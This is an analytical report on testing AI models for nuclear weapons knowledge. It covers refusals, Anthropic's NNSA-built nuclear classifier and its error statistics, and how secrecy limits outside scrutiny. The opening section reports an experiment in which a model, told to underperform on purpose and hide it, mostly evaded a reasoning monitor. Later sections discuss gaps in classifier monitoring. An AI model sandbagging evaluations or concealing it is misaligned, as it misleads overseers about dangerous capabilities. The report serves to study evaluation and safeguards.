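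Refusals can make a model's test score understate its abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a set of biology questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. Testing a model's public version could underestimate its nuclear weapons knowledge in the same way.

In principle, a model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the company also told it to hide that it was underperforming, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. The experiment does not show that models underperform without being told to, but if one did, a low score would be weak evidence that it lacked dangerous knowledge.

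OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later users may have better software, more time or cleverer ways of asking.

Negative results are still informative. If a dozen cleared experts spent weeks with an unrestricted model and got nothing useful, a less knowledgeable person with less time would probably not do much better with the same model. The experts would have known what to ask for and recognised it if the model produced it. The same result from an uncleared panel would support only the conclusion that the model gave no help that people relying on open knowledge could identify as dangerous.

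Repeating a fixed test on each new model also makes the results more useful. The absolute difficulty of the questions matters less, because a sudden rise in scores is informative even if nobody knows what score counts as dangerous. Scores on OpenAI's harder nuclear questions rose suddenly between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

### Work that needs no clearance

General nuclear knowledge is the easiest part to test openly. A university department could write and grade hundreds of questions on reactor physics, materials and radiation, and any developer could run them in an afternoon. A very low score would be mildly reassuring, but a high one would not show that a model could design a weapon. NNSA could use rising scores to decide which models to examine first.

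Testing refusals needs no answer key either. If a model declines a plain request for help with a nuclear weapon, the tester does not need to know the right answer. Testers can also check whether the model refuses too much. Anthropic gives the example of legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, which an overcautious system might block. The hard cases are harmless-looking questions that only a weapon designer would recognise as dangerous, and testing those requires cleared experts.

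Companies can test much of a model's planning ability in other fields. Like an ordinary engineering project, a weapons programme has to hire people, buy equipment, manage suppliers and fix what goes wrong. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons called it very strong at logistics and at choosing scenarios, and nothing suggests that it would lose those skills if the subject were nuclear. Companies can also test a model's ability to write simulation software by using civilian physics problems with published solutions. But only a cleared expert could judge whether the model applied these skills correctly to a real weapon.

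Testing radiological knowledge depends least on clearances. Hospitals and industry use strong radioactive sources, and the science of radiation exposure is mostly public. Details of how a particular site protects its material can be sensitive, but a test of general knowledge does not need them. Most of the topics in OpenAI's harder question set were radiological, and an outside engineer wrote the questions without any classified information. Secrecy therefore can't explain why OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra no radiological rating, or why Anthropic left radiological testing entirely to NNSA.

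## The nuclear classifier and what its published numbers show

Staff who are not allowed to see the classified answers can still watch for dangerous questions if someone with access tells them what to look for. On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear classifier for this purpose with NNSA and the national laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that labels conversations on nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. It is the only product of the partnership whose test results are public.

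The classifier assesses what a user seems to want, whereas NNSA's classified tests measure what a model knows. The classifier can therefore flag a conversation even when the model has nothing useful to offer. This answers part of Heidy Khlaaf's objection, summarised by the AI Now Institute, that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

### From red teaming to a list of warning signs

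After red teaming Claude for a year, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, but Anthropic does not name that level. The list is probably unclassified but restricted.

NNSA's indicators had to be specific to be useful, but a specific list of what worries a weapon designer could itself be classified, even if the individual items were not. NNSA may therefore have left out some of its best indicators. Outsiders cannot tell how much any omissions weakened the classifier.

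Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. Anthropic has not disclosed whether the classifier is a language model that reads the list as instructions or a smaller model trained on examples.

To test the classifier, NNSA and Anthropic needed conversations with known labels, but neither could supply real ones. NNSA's red-teaming transcripts might contain secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They used artificial test cases instead. NNSA provided example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate many more, some concerning and some benign. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they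 repeated the cycle.

This method also avoids breaking the rule against confirming secrets. A reviewer who agrees that a prompt is "concerning" is judging its subject and apparent purpose, and doesn't have to reveal whether any technical statement in it is true. NNSA could therefore check hundreds of labels for a company even though it could not return graded transcripts to that company.

Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's indicators and the test from NNSA's examples, so a high score mostly means that the classifier applies NNSA's ideas consistently. If the indicators omit some route to a weapon, the test prompts probably omit it too, and the omission does not lower the score. It helps that NNSA's reviewers know more than they could include in the indicators, but they were checking prompts that Anthropic had generated.

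Repeated refinement creates another problem, because a developer who corrects a tool after seeing its mistakes needs fresh examples to test the corrected version, much as a teacher can't reuse an exam after going through the answers in class. Anthropic did not say whether its final figures came from fresh prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes the company as using synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, while Anthropic's own account mentions them only for testing. If the same prompts were used for both, the figures are much less reliable.

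### About a dozen mistakes

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, labelled no benign prompt as concerning, and was correct in 96.2% of all its labels. The announcement and most of the press coverage led with the last figure, rounded to 96%.

Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, an error that wastes reviewers' time. It later corrected the story, because the classifier had actually mislabelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign, which lets dangerous conversations go unnoticed.

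Anthropic did not disclose how many prompts were concerning, but the three figures fit together for only one mix. As there were no false positives, every error was a missed concerning prompt. If *s* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

*s* × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962

which gives *s* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. With 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and 81 benign. The percentages do not quite work out in whole numbers for exactly 300. The smallest set above 300 that reproduces them has about 315 prompts, of which about 230 were concerning, and the classifier missed 12.

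A dozen misses are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the prompts were a random sample of concerning ones, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 9%. Anthropic did not describe the missed prompts, and what they had in common matters more than the exact rate. If they were unrelated, the classifier would probably catch someone who asked many questions. If they all concerned the same step towards a weapon, it might miss nearly everything about that step.

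The absence of false positives is also limited evidence, because the test included only 81 benign prompts. When a test produces no errors, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of trials, which here is about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign conversation in 27 would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 81. Even this assumes that the prompts were independent, and prompts generated from a small set of examples probably resemble one another.

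The 96.2% accuracy figure is the least useful of the three, because accuracy depends on what share of the prompts are concerning. On Anthropic's test set, a classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 73%. If only one real conversation in 100,000 is concerning, a classifier that never flags anything would be 99.999% accurate but miss every concerning conversation.

### When almost everyone is harmless

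The rarity of dangerous conversations also determines how far staff can trust an alarm. Let *r* be the share of conversations that are concerning, *d* the share of those that the classifier detects, and *f* the share of benign conversations that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Suppose that *r* is one in 100,000 and *d* is the published 94.8%. A million conversations then include 10 concerning ones, of which the classifier catches nine or ten. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on *f*:

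| False positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

The false positive rates and the one in 100,000 figure are illustrative, because Anthropic hasn't published either for real traffic. Anthropic writes that nuclear conversations are rare, so the concerning ones must be even rarer.

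At a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers would read about a thousand false alarms for each real one, and would soon expect every alarm to be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one benign conversation in 100,000. By the same rule of thumb, demonstrating that rate would take more than 300,000 benign test conversations with no errors.

The table is probably too pessimistic in applying a single error rate to all conversations. A nuclear classifier should have little trouble with recipes and homework essays, and the benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, which are harder to classify. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on anything nuclear and the classifier makes mistakes only on those, even the worst rate compatible with the test, 3.7%, would produce about 37 false alarms per million conversations. One alarm in five would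 then be real, and a small team could handle the alarms.

Whether the classifier is practical depends on numbers that Anthropic has and outsiders do not. One of them, the share of all conversations that the classifier flags, would settle most of the question. Almost all conversations are harmless, so the false positive rate cannot be much higher than that share. Anthropic could publish the share without revealing anything about weapons or about any user.

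### The classifier in use

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. Semafor reported that the tool could "block" concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. Anthropic, however, treated nuclear energy as a benign subject and described the classifier as a way to monitor conversations.

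A blocking system stops an answer before the user sees it, so every false alarm frustrates someone with a legitimate question. A monitoring system lets the answer through and alerts staff. A student who sets it off may never know, but it also doesn't stop a weapons programme from getting the one answer it still needs. Monitoring is better suited to catching people who need many conversations over weeks or months, as anyone trying to develop a weapon probably would.

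The same is true of partial coverage. Anthropic has not disclosed what percentage of traffic it monitored. If it was 10%, the chance of flagging any one concerning conversation was about 9.5%. Someone who held 20 such conversations would have had about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, if the chance of flagging each conversation was independent of the others. It would not be independent if the classifier consistently failed to recognise the kind of question that person asked.

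A classifier cannot catch anything in conversations it never screens, so coverage can matter more than accuracy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its biological weapons filters, which are separate from the nuclear classifier, had been switched off for eleven months on some of its contractors' conversations.

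Once in use, the classifier soon produced false positives, which it had not done in the test. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons in 2025, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second step, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about a country's enrichment programme may look suspicious on its own, but it looks like interest in the news when hundreds of similar ones arrive in the same week.

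Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic prompts were clear examples, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". It reports that the classifier still performed well in use, but gives no figures. The episode also suggests that false alarms may arrive in bursts, because a crisis increases the number of harmless nuclear conversations. A false positive rate measured in a quiet month could therefore be much lower than the rate during a month of war.

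A second review step can greatly reduce the base-rate problem. If the classifier has the 1% false positive rate from the table and, again for illustration, the review dismisses 99% of false alarms and keeps 90% of real ones, false alarms fall from 10,000 per million conversations to 100. The share of alarms that are real rises from one in 1,050 to about one in 13, but the share of concerning conversations that the whole system detects falls to about 85%. Grouping conversations for review also adds a risk, since a reviewer could dismiss a dangerous one along with a batch about the news.

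The evidence that the classifier catches real attempts comes from Anthropic's own red teamers, who sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing without knowing that the classifier was running. The classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one way, because the red teamers could not tailor their prompts to the classifier. But an employee trying to be alarming is probably easier to spot than someone posing as a student. Anthropic did not report how many prompts the red teamers sent or whether the classifier missed any, and gave no example of it catching a member of the public.

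Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, describes how the company tests and manages its biological safeguards, including classifiers that block conversations in real time, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and manual vetting of users who need an exemption. There is no comparable public account of the nuclear classifier. Rewards would be harder to run for the nuclear classifier, because a person without a clearance could not tell whether a successful attempt had extracted anything dangerous.

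Experience with blocking classifiers also gives reason to doubt that a false positive rate of zero would last. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution" while it worked to reduce the number. Cybersecurity comes up far more often than nuclear weapons, and Anthropic had already had plenty of chances to tune those classifiers.

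### A list that outsiders cannot see

Nobody without access to the risk indicators can judge how good they are. They might reflect decades of experience in weapon design, or be close to what a careful reader could compile from an encyclopaedia. The test results do not help show which is true, since a classifier could apply poor indicators perfectly.

Outsiders cannot easily test the classifier because it monitors conversations without showing users which ones it flags. If it blocked responses instead, a researcher could send harmless and worrying questions and count the refusals.

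The case for restricting the list is that it made the classifier possible. A public list would show foreign weapons programmes, and people trying to evade detection, what American experts look for. Anthropic's uncleared staff could not have used a classified one. Sharing a restricted list is a compromise that lets a company act on NNSA's advice even when NNSA cannot explain all its reasons.

This is a good argument for keeping the indicators private, but it does not explain why Anthropic published so little about the classifier's performance. The share of traffic it covered, the number of conversations it flagged and the number that reviewers confirmed as concerning would not reveal any indicator. The same is true of which languages it covers and what happens to a user after a confirmed alarm, including whether Anthropic tells the government.

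It is also unclear how much of the nuclear threat the list covers. Anthropic describes the indicators as warning signs of nuclear weapons development and does not mention radiological devices, theft of material or sabotage, which are more realistic aims for most non-state groups. These threats may be harder to put in a list. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the paper from its nuclear security workshops, notes that nuclear knowledge that is harmful in itself is difficult to identify in this area. Someone planning a theft might ask about staffing, transport or computer networks without mentioning anything recognisably nuclear.

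### Sharing with other developers

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum and called the partnership a possible "blueprint" for any AI developer. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

No developer other than Anthropic appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built a similar one with NNSA. The only news item on the Frontier Model Forum's page about its nuclear work is Axios' report of Anthropic's announcement. The Forum's research paper, published five months after that announcement, mentions classifiers that "flag keywords" as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's account, but does not report that any member has adopted such a classifier.

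A company could still have adopted it without the public knowing. Companies have little reason to advertise a monitoring system, and the Forum screens what it publishes on nuclear threats. But Anthropic publicised its classifier, and a competitor with a similar one would have had the same reasons to do so.

Adoption may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Anthropic can share its method and perhaps its software, but the indicators came from NNSA, which presumably decides who else may read them. Anthropic wrote of other developers building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", so each company might need its own agreement and rounds of checking, which would take up NNSA staff time.

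A company that publishes its model's weights would gain less from a classifier, because the classifier would not cover downloaded copies. The Frontier Model Forum raises two alternatives: removing certain information from models, and having the nuclear industry limit what it makes public. The first would still apply to downloaded copies, though the Forum notes that researchers don't yet know how well such filtering works.

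### What 2026 documents say about it

The August 2025 figures remain the only published measurements of the classifier. In its statement on the Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed the classifier among "past projects" with DOE, which may mean only that the two had finished building it.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still describes the work with NNSA as ongoing, saying that the agency's evaluations "inform the co-development of targeted safety measures". The section gives no new results and does not indicate whether the classifier had moved beyond its experimental stage. Anthropic's risk report from the same month covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. It has no nuclear category, and the classifiers it lists among the company's safeguards are meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic says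 it limited the report to the threats it considers most important, so the omission does not mean that the company switched the nuclear classifier off.

President Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology would not have turned off the classifier, because it runs on Anthropic's own traffic and does not need government computers. Anthropic already had the indicators and could keep using them unless NNSA's terms for sharing them forbid it.

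A lasting break would end NNSA's help in keeping the list of indicators up to date. NNSA drew the indicators from tests that began with the Claude models of 2024, which people mostly used to ask questions. By late 2026, users could give a model an engineering task that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a dangerous request might look like an ordinary software project. Anthropic's staff can adapt the classifier to new ways of using Claude, but only an expert with a security clearance can decide which of those projects would matter to a weapon designer. No public document shows that NNSA has revised the indicators since it first shared them.

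## How secrecy limits the growth of shared knowledge

Anthropic published three figures about the nuclear classifier, which let outsiders estimate how many mistakes it had made. They can't analyze NNSA's tests of what the models know in the same way, because neither the agency nor Anthropic appears to have published a score.

Knowledge about measurement grows when people can check and extend each other's work. This requires published methods, repeatable tests, results that can be compared across models and years, and a way to correct errors. AI testing often falls short of this even where nothing is secret. NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

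### What outsiders can check in other fields

Tests of hacking ability come closest to meeting these requirements. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing centres evaluated a Chinese model on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, and on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. They stated the computing limit for attacks on the network, disclosed that they had switched off some safeguards on American models to measure their full ability, and warned that the network had no defenders. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and another laboratory could run the same tasks to check the result.

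The two centres also put scores from different tests on a single scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Such a scale lets testers gradually replace old questions and still compare new models with earlier ones, as long as some questions overlap. Testers can also make simpler comparisons, as CAISI did two weeks earlier when it judged in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that another new Chinese model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before the Chinese model.

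Published numbers are especially useful when results seem to conflict, as they do in two biology trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to do laboratory work with language models or with only the internet. In the model group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. The methods explain much of the difference, because one trial took place at a laboratory bench and the other on computers.

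The laboratory result is also less reassuring than it looks. Its percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, which give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The models could therefore have nearly tripled the novices' chances without the trial detecting it. Any reader can do this calculation, and other researchers can design a larger trial or a different one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in a working laboratory.

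### What NNSA has published

The public record of the nuclear tests is nearly empty on all four requirements:

| Requirement | Public record of the nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| Published methods | No protocol, only Anthropic's outline of the secure setting and the year of red teaming |
| Repeatable tests | No questions, and no indication of whether NNSA puts the same ones to each model |
| Comparison across models and years | Two named models and no score for either |
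| Correction of errors | No error rates, no figures on how often graders agree and no published corrections |

The gaps mean that nobody outside the programme can tell whether it is careful. They are not evidence that the tests are poor, because NNSA may have the missing information in classified files.

The Department of Energy has said more about its own use of AI in weapons work. On the June 2025 page that assigns the testing to NNSA, it says that AI is "dramatically speeding up" the simulations it uses to maintain the stockpile, and that AI-enhanced manufacturing and certification might drastically reduce the time needed to field a new weapon. These statements are about experts with a working weapons programme, secret data and specialised tools, so they do not show what a commercial chatbot could do for anyone else, and the page gives no results on that question.

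Much of the burden of this secrecy falls on other developers. A company that wants to start its own nuclear testing can't learn from NNSA's mistakes, or even find out which kinds of question turned out to be useless. The Frontier Model Forum had a similar problem in its work on theft and sabotage at nuclear sites. It found that without realistic information about threats, companies struggle to design good evaluations or decide what result should count as dangerous. The Forum plans to develop shared methods that use no sensitive or classified information, an approach that is sensible for site security but less promising for weapon design.

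Secrecy also keeps biologists from learning anything from NNSA's year of red teaming Claude, even though NNSA can adopt anything they publish about measuring uplift.

### Why the questions have to stay secret

If NNSA posted 100 of its best questions online, they would show a new weapons programme what to study, because the people who wrote them know which problems are hard.

Posting the answers as well would be much worse, because it would give everyone some of the assurance that Livermore's young physicists could get only from an insider. It would also make unreliable models more useful, because anyone who can recognise a correct answer can keep asking until the model gives one.

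Publishing the test would also spoil it, because the questions and answers would probably end up in the training data of later models. Those models' scores would then be meaningless, as happens with mathematics tests, and a model that had memorised the answers about nuclear weapons would be more dangerous.

Nobody could undo the release of weapons information, which was also the judge's main concern in the *Progressive* case. Officials also can't predict which harmless-looking details a future model will be able to combine. Withholding a detail that is useless to a weapons program does a little damage to science, but releasing the wrong one may help a government build nuclear weapons years sooner.

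The case for secrecy is very strong for the questions and answers, but much weaker for the number of testers, the hours they worked and how often they disagreed.

### How much a score gives away

Information theory offers a rough way to compare possible releases. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model answers 100 secret questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so publishing the mark for each question reveals up to 100 bits. There are only 101 possible totals, from 0 to 100, so publishing the total reveals at most

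log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits

The actual amount is usually lower. If each mark were as unpredictable as a coin toss, for example, the total would reveal about 4.4 bits, because totals near 50 would be much more likely than totals near 0 or 100. Vaguer results reveal even less:

| What NNSA publishes | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each of 100 questions | 100 bits |
| Total score | 6.7 bits |
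| Low, medium or high | 1.6 bits |
| Above or below a threshold | 1 bit |

Each release adds to what an outsider can learn about a test. If NNSA published totals for different groups of the same 100 answers, an outsider would need at least 16 totals to be certain of recovering every mark, since 15 totals carry slightly less than the 100 bits required. The agency could therefore keep a running count of how much information it had released about each test.

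A release that removes only one bit of uncertainty can still be dangerous if it answers an important question. If NNSA announced that a model on general sale had scored 97, the test questions would still be secret, but a weapons programme could put its own questions to the model and have good reason to trust the answers. If one model scored 12 and another 60, the programme would know which to use. Publishing only the reassuring scores wouldn't solve the problem, because readers would soon guess what a missing score meant.

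Publishing how much models have improved would reveal less than publishing their test scores. NNSA could set the first model it tested at zero and report how many points later models had gained, using a scale like the one for hacking. A gain of 400 points could mean that a model had gone from answering 1% of the questions correctly to about 9%, or from 50% to about 91%. Companies and lawmakers would learn how fast models were improving, but someone trying to build a weapon would not learn whether to trust the newest one. A very large gain would still be revealing. NNSA could reduce that problem by publishing the figure a year late, or by reporting only the industry's best result without naming the model.

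Estimates of error would help readers interpret the trend. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a rise from 50 to 58 could easily be due to chance. Grading adds more uncertainty. NNSA could have two cleared experts grade the same answers separately and publish how often they agreed, which would reveal nothing about weapons. If they agreed on only 70% of the answers, readers would know to distrust small changes in the score.

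A description of the method would be useful even without any score. NNSA could state how many people tested a model, for how long, with what tools, and whether the safeguards were on. The length of a test is hardly sensitive, but some of the other details need care. If the agency disclosed that half its testers specialised in one part of a weapon, for example, it would hint at where it saw the greatest danger.

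NNSA gives Anthropic high-level metrics and guidance, so officials have presumably judged that some summary figures are safe to share with people without clearances. They could still have good reasons to keep those figures from the public, particularly figures about models in use. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has explained which figures could be made public.

### How weapons science grows in secret

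Researchers can build on each other's work even when it is secret. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs, and the government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give it a competitor. Each laboratory designed some of the warheads now in the stockpile, and each employs people who can study the other's classified designs, repeat its calculations and dispute its conclusions. Federal law requires the heads of the three weapons laboratories to assess the stockpile every year and to have those assessments challenged by "red teams" that include experts from the other laboratories. These teams criticise colleagues' work and do not attack AI models, as the term might suggest in this report.

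Scientists in this system publish their methods, repeat each other's work and correct mistakes, but only people with clearances can read the publications. The system depends on rivals who are good enough to find mistakes and have a reason to look for them. It also depends on records of past tests. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and scientists can still check new computer simulations against the old measurements. Staff have to stay long enough to learn what isn't in the records and teach it to their successors.

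NNSA could use the rivalry between its three weapons laboratories to check AI tests, as it does in weapons science. The laboratories already share a classified supercomputer that runs commercial models, so one could write a test, another could repeat it, and the two could compare their grades. No public source shows that they have done this. If a single team writes the questions, runs the test and grades the answers, the classified work may lack that check.

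Records are harder to keep for AI models than for warheads, which stay in the stockpile for decades, because a leading model has a successor within months. NNSA would need to save the exact version it tested, along with any tools and instructions the testers used, and its agreement with Anthropic may not allow it to keep a copy. With only the transcripts, a later team could regrade the old answers but could not ask the model new questions.

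AI testers also have no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion to settle disagreements. If one expert thinks an AI model's answer would save a weapons programme a year and another thinks it is useless, no government will run the experiment to find out who is right. Testers could compare teams working on harmless engineering problems with and without AI, but they would still have to judge how well the results applied to weapons.

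The laboratories have a staffing advantage because weapon designers often spend their whole careers there. The public record does not show whether the same people test AI models each year, or whether they do it between other duties. A team that changed completely with each model would probably repeat earlier teams' mistakes, even if its members had long experience with warheads.

Even an excellent system for sharing findings between the laboratories would leave most AI developers no better informed. Los Alamos can explain to Livermore why it reached a conclusion, but neither laboratory can give that explanation to an uncleared safety team at an AI company.

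### A partly open test in chemistry

Chemistry has a partly public test. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a research agreement it signed with the Commerce centre in February 2025. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions about laboratory work whose answers could serve legitimate research or harmful purposes. Chemists developed the questions, PhD-level experts reviewed them, and government specialists helped decide what the test should cover.

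Scale ran the questions on more than 30 models. They averaged about 50%, and the best scored around 67%. In a test of how much AI helps people, participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. Models often identified that a question could be misused but answered it anyway.

Scale published a paper and overall results but appears to have withheld the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the data is "held out" because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test and not the subject. Outsiders can therefore examine the design and compare models, but they can't run the test themselves or check the answer key for mistakes.

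NNSA could also keep its questions secret and publish its methods, though outsiders would be less able to catch errors. A chemistry department that doubted Scale's findings could check them by writing its own questions, which it could not do for warhead design. Without rival tests, readers would depend more on what NNSA disclosed about its methods and error rates.

Copying DualChem would also take time. Scale and the government took 20 months to go from agreement to published benchmark in a field where most of the relevant experts need no clearance. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry and that Scale could "easily" build such tests in any other field officials cared about. But Scale sells testing services, and the claim is surely wrong for nuclear weapons, because the company would depend on scarce cleared experts.

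### The pause at the Commerce centre

No law makes most AI test results secret from the start, as happens with nuclear weapons design, but officials can still restrict them. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Trump administration had told the Commerce centre to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out the president's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

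The order's plan for classified tests of hacking ability is firmer evidence that officials want more secrecy. Senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a 26 June letter to two White House officials that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Officials would then choose how much a company learns about its own model, much as they do with the nuclear tests. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable but asked the administration to let the centre publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers.

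Despite the pause, assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, after the reported instruction, but both models were Chinese. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary why officials had blocked the centre from publishing model assessments. Khanna also cited reports that its latest evaluations of Chinese models omitted findings on propaganda and censorship, a subject the centre was assigned to study under Trump's own AI Action Plan. Security is a reasonable argument for withholding details of how a model attacks computers, but it is hard to see how it applies to a finding that a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points.

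Some of the silence may have causes other than secrecy. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, but it had also lost staff, had no permanent director and received only $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The *Journal*'s report also described a dispute inside the administration over which agency should examine models, which may partly explain the pause.

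Less information is also available about the centre's access to models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Outsiders could still learn that the agreements had existed, but no longer had the official description of them.

The centre has continued to publish guidance on methods. On 24 November it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) NNSA could follow such guidance inside its secure facilities and announce that it had. Outsiders would then learn something about the quality of its tests without seeing any questions or scores.

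## Who can check the testers

If NNSA announced that its tests of AI models for nuclear knowledge followed good published guidance, the public could not confirm it. Someone from outside the programme would have to read the files, which legally requires the right clearance. That person would also have to know enough about weapons to recognise a badly chosen question or a wrong grade, and be free to tell the public at least whether the work was sound. Several institutions meet some of these conditions, but none obviously meets all.

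### Congress and its auditors

Members of Congress have the widest access. They can receive secret briefings without a clearance, although their staff need one. They also vote on NNSA's budget every year. A committee could ask which models the agency has tested, what it found and whether it still tests Claude.

But members mostly hear what the agency chooses to tell them, and few could judge a test of warhead knowledge. A committee could say publicly that it was worried, but could not explain why. Some of the best-documented questions from lawmakers in 2026 were about other agencies. Senator Budd's June letter concerned the NSA, and Representative Khanna's August letter concerned the Commerce Department's testing centre.

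Congress's own researchers work largely from public documents, which limits them too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. It made two useful points that any careful reader of the same documents could have made: the order did not define the models it covered, and the Commerce centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about testing.

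The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can go further, because it audits agencies on Congress's behalf. It already examines NNSA's weapons programmes, has staff with the necessary clearances, and can give committees a classified report while publishing an unclassified version. GAO published the findings and methods of its covert 2026 chatbot tests, along with the companies' comments, which shows that a government body can report publicly on tests of commercial AI models. Those tests didn't examine nuclear weapons knowledge or review NNSA's work.

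GAO's auditors could establish how many models NNSA tested, how long each test took, whether two experts graded the answers separately and whether the findings reached the developer in time for it to act on them. They would find it harder to judge whether a question about warheads was a good one. Congress would also probably have to prompt the audit, since GAO starts most of its work at a committee's request or because a law requires it.

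Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the June order gives GAO no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. The missing summary is the more serious omission. GAO's powers come from statute, so it can audit a programme even though the order gives it no role. But no agency has to write a yearly public summary unless a law or an order requires it.

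### The inspector general and cleared scientists

DOE's inspector general investigates waste, fraud and broken rules in the department and among its contractors, and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. Laboratory staff routinely take complaints to the inspector general's office, which gives it an advantage over GAO. A tester who thought managers had softened a finding could report it there without leaking anything.

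The DOE inspector general's office is better suited to checking whether NNSA followed its procedures than whether those procedures were good. Its independence is also limited, as President Trump showed in January 2025 when he dismissed DOE's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, is better equipped than the auditors to judge the science. Many of its members hold clearances for nuclear weapons data. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' estimates of how plutonium ages inside warheads. The public version of its report left out the classified measurements but gave the main conclusion, that the plutonium parts of most warhead types should last at least a century. Outsiders still had to trust JASON, but they no longer had to rely only on the laboratories.

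A similar panel could check NNSA's AI tests with fairly little work. Suppose one grade in ten is wrong. The chance that 30 randomly chosen answers were all graded correctly is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a panel that regraded 30 answers would find at least one mistake about 96% of the time. It could then publish the number of disagreements without revealing any questions. The panel would also have to read the whole set of questions, because accurate grades are of little use if the testers asked about the wrong things.

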